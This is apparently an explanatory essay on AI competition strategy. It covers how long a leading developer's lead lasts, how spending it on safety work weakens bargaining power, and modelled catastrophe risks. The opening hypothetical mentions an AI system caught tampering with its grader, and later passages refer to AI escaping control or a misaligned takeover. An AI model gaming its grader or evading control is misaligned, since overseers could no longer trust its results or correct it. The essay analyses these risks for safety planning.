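# How an AI developer's lead can buy time for safety work, and what spending it does to bargaining position

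## What a lead is and why it matters for safety

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each tries to stay ahead of the others. Many researchers, and some of the people who run these companies, think that a sufficiently capable system could cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping its developers' control. Nobody yet knows how to rule that out. A developer that is ahead has some time to work on the problem, because it can slow down for a while and still be in front. Being ahead also gives it bargaining power if it tries to persuade its rivals to slow down with it.

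Suppose one of two AI developers is three months ahead of the other. Its engineers are halfway through training a new system. They caught the previous system tampering with the program that graded its work, and they think they have fixed the cause but are not sure. The rival is building a similar system and, at its present speed, will reach the leader's current position in three months.

The leader could press on and keep its three-month lead, its customers and a good deal of influence over how the rest of the industry behaves. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, stresses this influence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a leading company can do more to move others towards responsible habits than one further back, though he grants that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. But pressing on would not resolve the engineers' doubt about the new system.

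The leader could instead stop and use the three months to test the system and fix any problems it finds. It could also propose to the rival that both slow down, so that neither has to test its system while the other gains ground.

The leader needs the same three-month lead for both repairs and bargaining. Suppose it pauses for two months to check its system while the rival keeps building. Its lead is now one month. If the checks have found a fault that takes six months to fix, the leader has only one month to work on it before the rival catches up. If it offers the rival a deal at this point, the rival can hold out for better terms because it expects to catch up within weeks if the talks fail. The leader could have bargained with its full three-month lead by making the offer at the start. But to keep that lead during the talks, it would have had to continue building, perhaps with the fault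 still in the system.

### Measuring how far ahead a developer is

The three months in this example are a *lead*, the time since the leader was where its nearest rival is now. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two countries, distinguishes the lead from two quantities easily confused with it. The *capability gap* is the difference between what the two developers' systems can do, measured on some scale of ability. The *catch-up time* is how long the rival would take to draw level if the leader stopped completely.

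When progress speeds up, a developer's lead over a rival can stay the same in months while the gap in their capabilities grows quickly. Gan imagines a stretch of development that lasts 18 months at full speed, from the first AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan puts capability on a scale from 0 to 1 between those two points. Because each system helps to build the next, the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A three-month lead therefore covers a tenth of the scale on average during the first 15 months, and half of it in the final stretch. The scenario is illustrative, and nobody has measured these figures.

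Catch-up time differs from the lead for another reason. Some of a follower's progress comes from the leader's work, through published papers, copying, hiring and theft, which is usually called *diffusion*. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to pick up, so it slows as it gets close. A leader may therefore be able to stop for longer than its lead in months would suggest. In the opening example, a two-month stop shortened the lead by exactly two months, which leaves out this effect. Leads are short by most accounts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) relies on the same estimate.

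A developer *spends* its lead when it gives up part of it by slowing or stopping the work that makes its systems more capable, and uses the time for safety.

### Racing, pacing and pausing

A developer can slow down by degrees. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms that each choose a speed between zero and one at every moment. Speed one is *racing* and speed zero is *pausing*. The model represents safety as a threshold that rises steadily as researchers learn more and institutions prepare. A firm that is *pacing* develops at an intermediate speed, only as fast as the threshold rises. In the model, a pair of firms that keeps exactly to the threshold runs no risk. Real developers have no such threshold to follow, so they have to judge whether safety has kept up.

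Amodei (2026) uses "pacing" in a similar sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. It does not mean that companies stop training models. A company can therefore pace and still release new models, which a company that has paused its capability work can't do for long.

*Safety work* is the research, testing and security that developers do to lower the chance that a system causes a catastrophe. It includes alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Safety work competes with speed because it uses engineers and chips that could be training the next model, and the chips are also needed to serve paying customers. A six-week check also delays a release by six weeks,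 unless the developer goes ahead without it. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety and the rest for serving customers.

The danger that safety work is meant to reduce can be measured as a *hazard*, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year. The total is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's chance applies only if no catastrophe happened in the months before.

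Gan follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in tracing hazard to two sources. What Gan calls state hazard is the danger of having a system of a given ability in use, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability moves, not on how long the move takes. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. In the opening example, the leader's customers still have the previous system, the one that tampered with its grader, for all three months. Slowing down is therefore safer only if what the safety researchers learn in the added months outweighs the added exposure to systems already in use.

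### Why neither developer slows by itself

The leader needs to offer a joint slowdown because the rival may have no reason to slow down otherwise. The reason is easier to see in a case with no lead, where two equal developers, A and B, each choose once between slowing and racing.

Gan gives numbers for two rival countries that each choose whether to race or slow down, and the same numbers work for two companies. Survival is worth 1 to each side, and control of the technology is worth another 4. The sides share control equally if they make the same choice, but if only one races, it gets full control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both slow down, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a side's payoff, and slowing down subtracts 0.2. The values are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the ones for survival and control.

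| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| A races | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

The 2.5 in the top left is a 90 percent chance of surviving multiplied by a payoff of 3 (1 plus half of 4), minus 0.2 for slowing. A developer that races against a slow rival has only an 80 percent chance of surviving, but if it survives it gets 1 plus all of 4, so the result is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

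If B slows, A gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by slowing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. B can reason the same way, so both race and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both slowed. Game theorists call this pattern a *prisoner's dilemma*. The outcome in which both race is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both slowing is not an equilibrium here, because either developer could move from 2.5 to 3.2 by racing instead. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and both developers like the only one in this table less than joint restraint.

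*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out the Nash equilibrium of an AI race in which each team has a reason to finish first, even if that means skimping on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, describes the result as one where every company invests less in safety than it would like and the companies keep roughly the same relative positions. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that competitive pressure stops any one company from slowing down alone.

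The dilemma in the table depends on the order of the four payoffs, which in turn depends on how dangerous a lone racer is, so the table doesn't prove that developers must race. If the chance of catastrophe when only one side races rises from 20 to 40 percent and everything else stays the same, the payoff from racing against a slow rival falls from 3.2 to 2.2, which is less than the 2.5 from slowing together. Both slowing and both racing are then Nash equilibria, and the problem becomes one of trust, because each developer would slow if it were confident that the other would.

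The table also leaves out the possibility that one developer has a lead. The figure of 0.6 depends on the assumption that a developer that slows alone loses all control of the technology to the other. A developer three months ahead can slow for some weeks without that loss. While its lead lasts, it can choose to be careful on its own and give up only what it can accept losing, a choice that neither A nor B has.

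### What a lead is worth in a negotiation

Someone selling a flat can turn down a low offer if a second buyer is waiting, but probably can't if they have to move out by Friday, and a shrewd buyer will notice. A side's *disagreement payoff* is what it can expect if there is no deal. Its *bargaining position* is the share of the deal's benefits it can expect, given both sides' disagreement payoffs.

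In the table, A and B each get 1.0 if they fail to agree and race, and 2.5 if they make a deal that holds. Their fallbacks are the same, so neither has an edge over the other. If one of them is three months ahead, it has the better fallback, because it is more likely to win the race if talks fail. It can use that to ask for more, such as that the rival open its data centres to inspectors first or stop at a lower level of capability. Every month the leader spends on repairs brings the two fallbacks closer together. Economists have formal ways to calculate how the split then changes, but the example of the flat is enough to show the direction.

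A leader has two good reasons to want a deal even if it could slow down alone. First, fixing its own system doesn't make the rival's any safer, and a catastrophe that began in the rival's data centre would reach the leader too. Second, a deal could yield far more time for safety work than any lead. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much time they would make available for that work. A leading company that relies on its own lead has two to nine months. A determined effort by the US government might secure one to three years, and strong international cooperation might allow ten. These figures are planning assumptions, but the gap between nine months and ten years explains why a leader might save its lead for bargaining, even when it doubts that its own system is safe.

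People who write about strategy often want a lead to provide both time for safety work and bargaining power. *chanamessinger's shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should keep its lead, then use it to allow a margin of safety during the most dangerous period and to negotiate from a position of strength. A long enough lead might allow both, but using a short one for safety work removes the advantage needed for negotiation.

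The order of a leader's actions also matters. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious, and then push hard for an international slowdown. The pause is itself an opening move in the negotiation, because giving up part of the lead is more convincing than a statement. If the talks fail, Lifland would have the country resume as slowly as it can without losing to China, but the pause will already have used up some of the months that would have let it go slowly.

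Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He and Lifland disagree partly about how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. If Amodei is closer to the truth, the months a leader can gain by slowing down on its own are a substantial part of the time it needs. If Lifland is closer, no lead is long enough, and a lead is valuable mostly for the agreement it can help bring about. Without knowing which of them is right, a leader has to decide when to spend its lead on safety and when to keep it to bargain with.

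## How large leads are and how long they last if the leader stops

How much time a leader has for safety work depends on how far ahead it is and how fast its rivals would catch up if it stopped. Published test scores give a fair idea of the size of the lead. How fast rivals would catch up is harder to know, because a follower's progress depends partly on what the leader is doing.

### Present leads

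Researchers usually measure a lead by counting the months between the follower's best model and the leader's first model that scored as well on the same tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests into a single score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six and a half months in late 2026, based on dozens of tests.

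For about two years, people in the industry have put the American lead over Chinese models at roughly six to 12 months. In January 2025, BGR's *DeepSeek isn't as great as it seems* quoted Amodei as saying that a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models seven to ten months older. A year later, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, estimated the gap at about six months, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. These estimates probably aren't independent, since everyone is looking at much the same public models.

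A leading company's nearest rival is usually much closer behind it than Chinese developers are. Amodei added that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The three-month lead in the opening example is therefore about as large as a company can hope for, and a company that slowed down alone would probably lose first place to an American competitor before any Chinese developer caught up.

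Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tells Fast Company Middle East that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models by about three to six months. That is slightly shorter than the average lag for Chinese models, even though most Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, so these figures are accurate only to within a few months.

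### What public models leave out

Date matching relies on models that outsiders can use, so it can miss a better one that a developer hasn't released. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a critic of Anthropic, reports that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei said afterwards that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anyone comparing released models in March would have underestimated Anthropic's lead.

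If the leader and the follower both hold models back, the resulting errors in estimates of the lead partly cancel, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, claims that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, describes a common American worry that China, though months behind on every general benchmark, has some advantage that benchmarks miss. Qian thinks the worry is mostly ill-informed. For example, people mistake a Chinese ambition for an achievement, or a large stock of some resource for a capable model.

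A lead measured in months also doesn't show how much of the follower's progress depended on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* likens Chinese developers to a cyclist who keeps up with less effort by riding close behind another. Besides what they can copy or steal, they benefit from methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

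### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

Diffusion fades as a follower draws near, and Gan turns this into a formula for catch-up time.

The formula needs three quantities: the constant speed at which the follower's own research moves it forward, *a*; the capability gap when the leader stops, *G*; and the fixed share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, *d*. When the leader stops, the follower's speed is therefore *a* + *dG*. The ratio of the diffusion part to the research part, *u* = *dG*/*a*, measures how heavily the follower depends on the leader. If *u* is 1, half of that initial speed comes from diffusion, and if *u* is 4, four fifths does.

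Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed. When the remaining gap is *g*, that speed is *a* + *dg*, which equals *d* × (*g* + *a*/*d*). The quantity *g* + *a*/*d* therefore shrinks by the same proportion every month, as a radioactive sample does, and after *t* months it is e^(−*dt*) times its starting value. The follower draws level when *g* reaches zero. By then *g* + *a*/*d* has fallen from *G* + *a*/*d* to *a*/*d*, so

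e^(−*dt*) = (*a*/*d*) / (*G* + *a*/*d*) = 1 / (1 + *u*)

and taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *d*

To compare this with the lead in months, suppose the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped. Both were then moving at speed *a* + *dG*, so the lead was the gap divided by that speed, *G* / (*a* + *dG*). Dividing the catch-up time by the lead leaves an expression that depends only on *u*:

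*T* / lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

For a three-month lead, the formula gives these catch-up times:

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | *u* | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.0 months |
| Half | 1 | 4.2 months |
| Four fifths | 4 | 6.0 months |

(At *u* = 0 the expression itself has no value, but it approaches 1 as *u* gets small.)

Suppose *u* is 4 and the follower covers one unit of capability a month before the stop, so that the gap is three units. The follower's own research supplies 0.2 of each unit. One month after the leader stops, the gap is 2.1 units. It is about 1.5 after two months, 0.9 after three, 0.5 after four and 0.2 after five. The follower gains almost as much in the first month as in the last three before it catches up.

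A leader that spent two months on repairs would therefore lose only about a month and a half of its lead. When it resumed at its old speed of one unit a month, the follower would have less to copy and would be moving at about 0.6 units a month, so the gap would widen again towards three units. Gan does not work through this case, but it follows from the same equation. A leader can regain part of its lead over a rival that mostly copies, provided that the rival does not use the pause to build up its own research.

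A follower that catches up may also still lose the race. Gan simulates a leader that stops for 36 months while the follower continues. The follower overtakes the leader but then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the pace the leader would manage from the same position. After restarting, the leader still finishes first, at about month 40. The blogger Zvi argues similarly, without a model, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the United States has a larger lead than Amodei thinks, especially if the fear is that China would catch up and then push the frontier a long way by itself. Losing first place temporarily could still be serious if the new leader could use its advantage immediately, for instance militarily.

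### Where the twelve-month estimate comes from

For the United States and China, Gan uses a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, both of which are judgements from the AI Futures Project. Gan then calculates that these numbers are consistent if diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress. With the same catch-up time, that share would have to be 94 percent for a lead of four months and 58 percent for a lead of eight. Nobody has measured the share directly, so the 12 months is an assumption rather than a result of the model.

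The catch-up time in Gan's scenario may well be too long. The scenario assumes that the follower's own research moves only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow. But according to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, so China has about 6 percent as much. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a sixteenth of the computing power would give a quarter of the leader's speed, about twice what the scenario allows. When Gan raises the follower's own research to roughly that level and lowers diffusion to match, the catch-up time falls to 9.1 months.

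ChinaTalk's estimate also suggests a shorter time. If diffusion supplied 80 percent of China's progress and suddenly ended, China would take about nine months to fall another seven months behind. If it would instead take two years, diffusion supplied only about 30 percent, and a six-month lead would allow a stop of about seven months. Both checks are rough, because the national totals include computing power that serves customers and nobody knows how long China's benefit from following took to accumulate. Still, a government planning to stop on its own would be unwise to count on the full 12 months.

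### Slowing without stopping

A leader that slows down but keeps moving widens the gap at its own speed, *v*, while the follower narrows it by *a* through its own research and by *dG* through copying. The gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/*d*. If the leader moves faster than the follower's own research (*v* > *a*), the follower never overtakes. If the leader is slower, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader completes its development first.

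To stay ahead, a leader therefore has to move faster than *a*, which may be far below the follower's actual speed. In the example where *u* is 4, a leader that drops to half speed moves at 0.5 units a month, still above the follower's *a* of 0.2. The gap shrinks from 3 units and levels off at 1.1.

This leader keeps its lead indefinitely, but slowing down shortens the time it can later stop before the follower catches up. At full speed, it could have stopped for six months. After half a year at half speed, it could stop for 4.1 months, and eventually for only 3.4. If it then discovers a fault that takes five months to fix, it can no longer stop to fix it without losing its lead, as it could have at the start.

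In Gan's fuller simulation, where progress accelerates, the leader can stay ahead with as little as 0.86 percent of its computing power in capability research, compared with the half it uses at full speed. The figure is so low partly because the simulated follower does little research of its own. It is also low because the simulation assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a leader that gives up three quarters of its research computing power loses only half its speed. ChinaTalk expects the same in reality. Because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, it argues, American companies could give up a large share of theirs and lose less of their lead than people think.

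At 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. A leader at the smallest safe share ends its development with practically no catch-up time. With a 5 percent share, the leader's catch-up time falls to 4.5 months at its lowest point, compared with 9.9 months for a leader that never slows. The timing of a slowdown also matters. When Gan has the leader slow just enough to keep the monthly hazard under a fixed ceiling, most of the delay comes near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, and the catch-up time drops to 1.5 months.

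### Making a lead last longer

A leader, or its government, can also lengthen the catch-up time by reducing the follower's own research or the diffusion it relies on. Gan finds that, for small changes, cutting the follower's own research by 1 percent adds 1 percent of the lead to the catch-up time, while cutting diffusion by 1 percent adds 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the two are equally effective, and a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months.

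Cutting a rival's research gains more time than cutting diffusion by the same percentage when the rival copies less. If the rival would take 4.2 months to close a three-month lead, a 10 percent cut in its research adds about nine days, and a 10 percent cut in diffusion adds three or four. Security measures gain no time against a rival that copies nothing.

Gan also simulates larger changes:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses as long as it can |
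|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Own research a quarter slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Half as much diffusion | 14.9 months | 18% |

The probabilities come from an illustrative scenario in which a race at full speed ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. They also rest on the assumption that the danger ends once one country completes development. If the follower's systems stay dangerous until it finishes too, the 29 percent in the table becomes 94 percent, and a longer lead helps far less.

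Export controls on chips slow the follower's own research by limiting its computing power. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that China meaningfully lags only in computing power, specifically in its ability to make enough AI chips at home. Anthropic cites an analysis that projects the total computing power of the chips produced by the Chinese company Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. However, some chips still get past the controls through smuggling and legal loopholes. Stopping this might not gain much time by itself. Under Gan's square-root assumption, a follower's research computing power must fall by about 44 percent to slow its research by a quarter, and that slowdown adds only a month and a half to the lead.

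Supporters of export controls have hoped for a much longer lead. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports that in early 2025 Amodei wanted the United States to use the controls to hold a two-year lead over China and spend part of it on safeguards. In May 2026 Anthropic still thought a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible if the United States closed loopholes in the controls and stopped large-scale copying of its models. The measured gap has stayed near seven months. The controls may have kept it from shrinking, though that would be hard to tell from the figures. Anthropic also competes with the companies whose chip supply it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in the controls.

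Companies can slow diffusion through their own security. One target is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. Better account checks would make this harder, as would releasing models later. ChinaTalk supposes that distillation and similar methods gain China six months. On that assumption, if American companies held each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the best available models might hardly change.

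Delaying a release does little to prevent theft, though. The unreleased model is still on the company's servers, where a thief can reach it, and it is more valuable than any model on the market.

A leader should allow some kinds of diffusion. In Gan's pessimistic case, where the follower's systems stay dangerous until it has finished, the chance of catastrophe after the leader's longest pause falls from 94 to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. The leader would therefore want to share its methods for controlling models and guard its methods for building stronger ones, to the extent that it can tell them apart.

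A larger lead does not guarantee that anyone will use it to slow down. Qian spoke to people in Washington who wanted the United States to get further ahead before slowing down, but none of them had a clear answer when asked how far ahead would be enough. Gan's formula gives an answer, but only after someone has decided how long a pause they want. For a six-month pause against a rival that gets half its progress from diffusion, a lead of about 4.3 months is enough.

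### Do the figures suit companies?

Gan fits the model to two countries, one of which has far less computing power than the other. The leading American companies are more evenly matched, so their situation is closer to another of Gan's cases, in which the follower is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing. This follower catches up in 4.4 months, less time than the leader needed to make the same progress, because computing power has grown in the six months since. The same growth shortens catch-up time during an agreed pause, even if neither side cheats at first. By the same equation, a company with a three-month lead over an equally equipped rival could stop for only about 2.6 months before the rival caught up.

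The formula also includes only one leader for followers to copy. If four companies are within a few months of each other and the one in front stops, the others still publish papers and hire each other's staff. A follower can keep learning from whichever company is now ahead, so its progress need not slow as it approaches the company that stopped.

For a company three months ahead, a catch-up time of two and a half to four months therefore seems a better guess than six. Amodei's account of Mythos fits this range, since he says a four-month delay used up a large part of Anthropic's lead of several months. This isn't strong evidence, because Anthropic delayed a release but continued its research.

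### When the same months cover more ground

A three-month lead in late 2026 also represents a larger gap in capability than it did a year earlier. Amodei thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of its development work to its own models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, it estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. At that rate, three months of progress would cover about as much as six months did a year earlier.

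When AI models help with AI research, the leader benefits most at any given moment, because its model is better than that of a rival a few months behind. In Gan's scenario, the same computing power produces capability ten times as fast at the end of the development period as at the beginning.

This doesn't necessarily give the leader more time. If the follower's research also doubles in speed, then *a* and *G* both double, while *u* and the catch-up time stay the same. The catch-up time lengthens only if the leader's research speeds up and the follower's doesn't. Once the leader stops, its model no longer improves, while the follower's research gets faster with each model it builds. A company three months ahead may then have no more time to check its newest system than it would have had a year earlier, even though its systems now change twice as much in three months.

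## What the time can be spent on

A developer that stops training stronger models frees engineers and chips, and gains some months to use them. In the opening example, the engineers who had been building the new system could investigate why the previous one tampered with its grader, and could run their experiments on the chips that had been training the new system.

The extra months also allow longer testing, both before the company's own staff start using a model and before customers do. Testing before staff use it matters because a model that writes the company's code can do damage inside the company before any customer has seen it. But once a developer has trained a model to pass a particular test, a pass is no longer independent evidence that the model is safe. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei therefore recommends that developers treat interpretability results like a hidden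 exam, consulting them rarely during a training run and being very reluctant to train on them. He also describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one team deliberately put a fault into a model and several other teams worked out what was wrong, some of them with interpretability tools.

Part of the time can go into security. A developer that holds back a strong model for months has to make sure that nobody steals it and that it can't escape.

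The leader's newest model is also a better research assistant than any its competitors have. The leader can use it for safety research for a few months before using it to help build a successor. If the leader does both at once, the successor may be ready before the safety research is, and the successor will need checking too.

### How safety work lowers the danger

Gan puts the effect of safety research into a formula for the hazard at any moment:

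hazard = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

*h* is the monthly state hazard from the system in use, *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and *v* is how fast capability rises. Both *h* and *k* are higher for stronger systems. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion. During a pause *v* is zero, so only the state hazard remains, and it falls as *S* grows.

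With safety research at its usual 5 percent of computing power, *S* grows by 0.086 a month in Gan's scenario. A month of research therefore removes 8.3 percent of the hazard at every later stage, and a year removes about 64 percent. Gan chose this rate, which nobody has measured, to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a government cap on each company's risk, with outside assessors, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent.

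The 75 percent figure is also a judgement, and a high one. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The results that follow are therefore more useful for comparing ways to spend a lead than for predicting how dangerous AI will be.

Suppose the leader pauses for 12 months at the start of the scenario, when AI has just automated software engineering, and afterwards develops along the same path as it would have without the pause. The chance of catastrophe then depends heavily on what it does with its chips:

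| Use of computing power during the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| All of it serves customers | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5 percent | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the half that capability research used | 15% |
| All of it goes to safety research | 9% |

Gan reports the 40 and 15 percent figures, and those for the other two pauses follow from the same formula. All four pauses use up 12 months of lead. Even the pause spent only on serving customers helps a little, because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no chips of its own. For example, a company can learn by studying the models it already has in use.

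The table leaves out the follower, whose systems also add risk. When both developers race, the leader's systems account for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research chips to safety, the risk falls to 29 points, with 19 from the leader's systems and 10 from the follower's. The leader's safety work does not reduce those 10 points unless the follower adopts it.

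### What money can buy

A company with twice its rival's revenue can hire more safety researchers and give them more chips. But if the rival will have an equally good model next month, the company can't delay its own by three months without losing first place. Only a technical lead allows that. A company with a technical lead but little money can delay a release, but it can't pay for much safety work during the delay.

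In Gan's scenario, extra chips are a poor substitute for time. Four times as many chips make safety research only 1.5 times as fast. Giving it every chip the company has, 20 times the usual share, would make it 2.7 times as fast. Researchers need eight months to halve all later hazard at the usual share, and 2.9 months with every chip. These numbers come from Gan's assumptions, but it is plausible that extra chips help less and less, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

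Spending more money on safety can still lower the risk considerably. In the simulation with a racing follower, the leader can raise safety's share of its chips from 5 to 25 percent without slowing down, by taking chips away from serving customers. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 57 percent, and the leader keeps its whole lead to bargain with or use for a later pause.

### When to pause

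A month of delay early in development can be worth far more than a month near the end. Gan calculates its worth as the hazard it saves:

value of a month = safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of waiting

At the start of the scenario, nearly all the danger is still ahead, and the systems in use are almost harmless, with a state hazard of about 0.2 percent a month. By the end, a month at the full-speed hazard would bring a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. Near the end, little danger remains for new safety knowledge to reduce, while a pause keeps a very dangerous system in use for longer. From about month 16.7 of the 18, a pause adds more danger than it removes, even if all the research chips go to safety.

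By the same formula, a 12-month pause that starts in month 15, when capability is halfway up the scale, leaves a 51 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 15 percent for the same pause at the start. By month 15 the leader has faced a quarter of the total danger of developing at full speed. It faces almost as much again during the pause, because the system it is using is much stronger than the one it had at the start.

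This makes waiting look like a plain mistake, but the calculation assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage and that its results never go out of date. Either assumption could be wrong. Stronger models may be much better at safety research, and what researchers learn from a weak model may not apply to a strong one. Gan varies both:

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe with the best start |
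|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

In the last case, a leader that paused at the start would face a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, and waiting nine months lowers that by only three points. Pausing early is the best choice or close to it in all four cases. Whether to pause early is less clear if development takes longer. When Gan stretches the scenario from 18 to 36 months and includes a racing follower, the best time for the leader to pause moves to month 14.8, and a pause then leaves a 49 percent chance of catastrophe.

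Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* advises an imaginary responsible developer to increase capability aggressively at first and to spend most of its safety resources on preparation: raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to have AI do safety research, and preparing extreme security. The developer would choose what to do next only once AI has made AI software research perhaps three times as fast. One option would be a long coordinated pause.

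The two recommendations are closer than they look, because Gan's scenario begins only when AI has automated software engineering. An "early" pause in that scenario could come around when Redwood's developer stops preparing and starts to choose. Together, they suggest that a leader should keep its lead until its models can do much of the research, and then spend it soon.

No clear signal will mark that moment. If capability covers the second half of the scale in three months, a developer that waits for clear signs of danger may have only weeks left in which a pause would help. But pausing at the first sign of faster research risks using up the lead on models too weak to help much.

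### Slowing throughout or only near the end

Instead of stopping, a leader can slow down over the whole period, or only when its systems become dangerous. Gan simulates several versions with the follower still racing:

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the danger ends when one country finishes | Chance if each country's systems stay dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
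| Pauses for 12 months and moves research chips to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its chips to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Slows throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Slows only to stay under a risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Does its research with older models | 87% | 97% |

The leader that slows throughout puts 5 percent of its chips into capability research and 25 percent into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. In the middle column, it ends up with 12 points more risk than the leader that pauses. However, the pause lasts until the follower catches up, while the leader that slows could still stop for at least 4.5 months at any point. A leader that wants to keep something to bargain with might accept the extra risk.

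The last two rows represent the AI Futures Project's proposals for regulating companies. Under a *risk ceiling*, outside assessors estimate each company's hazard and keep it within a limit, such as 1 percent a month. Under a lag on research models, a company may use only models above a certain age, such as nine months, to develop new ones. This weakens the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Both rules would help if the leader were alone in the world. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the lag lowers it to 68 percent.

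If the follower races, both rules are worse than having the leader race too, because they delay the leader at the wrong time. Neither slows it much in the first year, when hazard is low and a new model is only slightly better than an old one. The ceiling starts to constrain the leader in about month 13. From then on the leader moves slowly through the most dangerous levels of capability, and the follower, which no rule restrains, nearly catches up. Both countries then have very dangerous systems in use for months. The follower's systems account for 13 points of the risk in a race, but for 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag.

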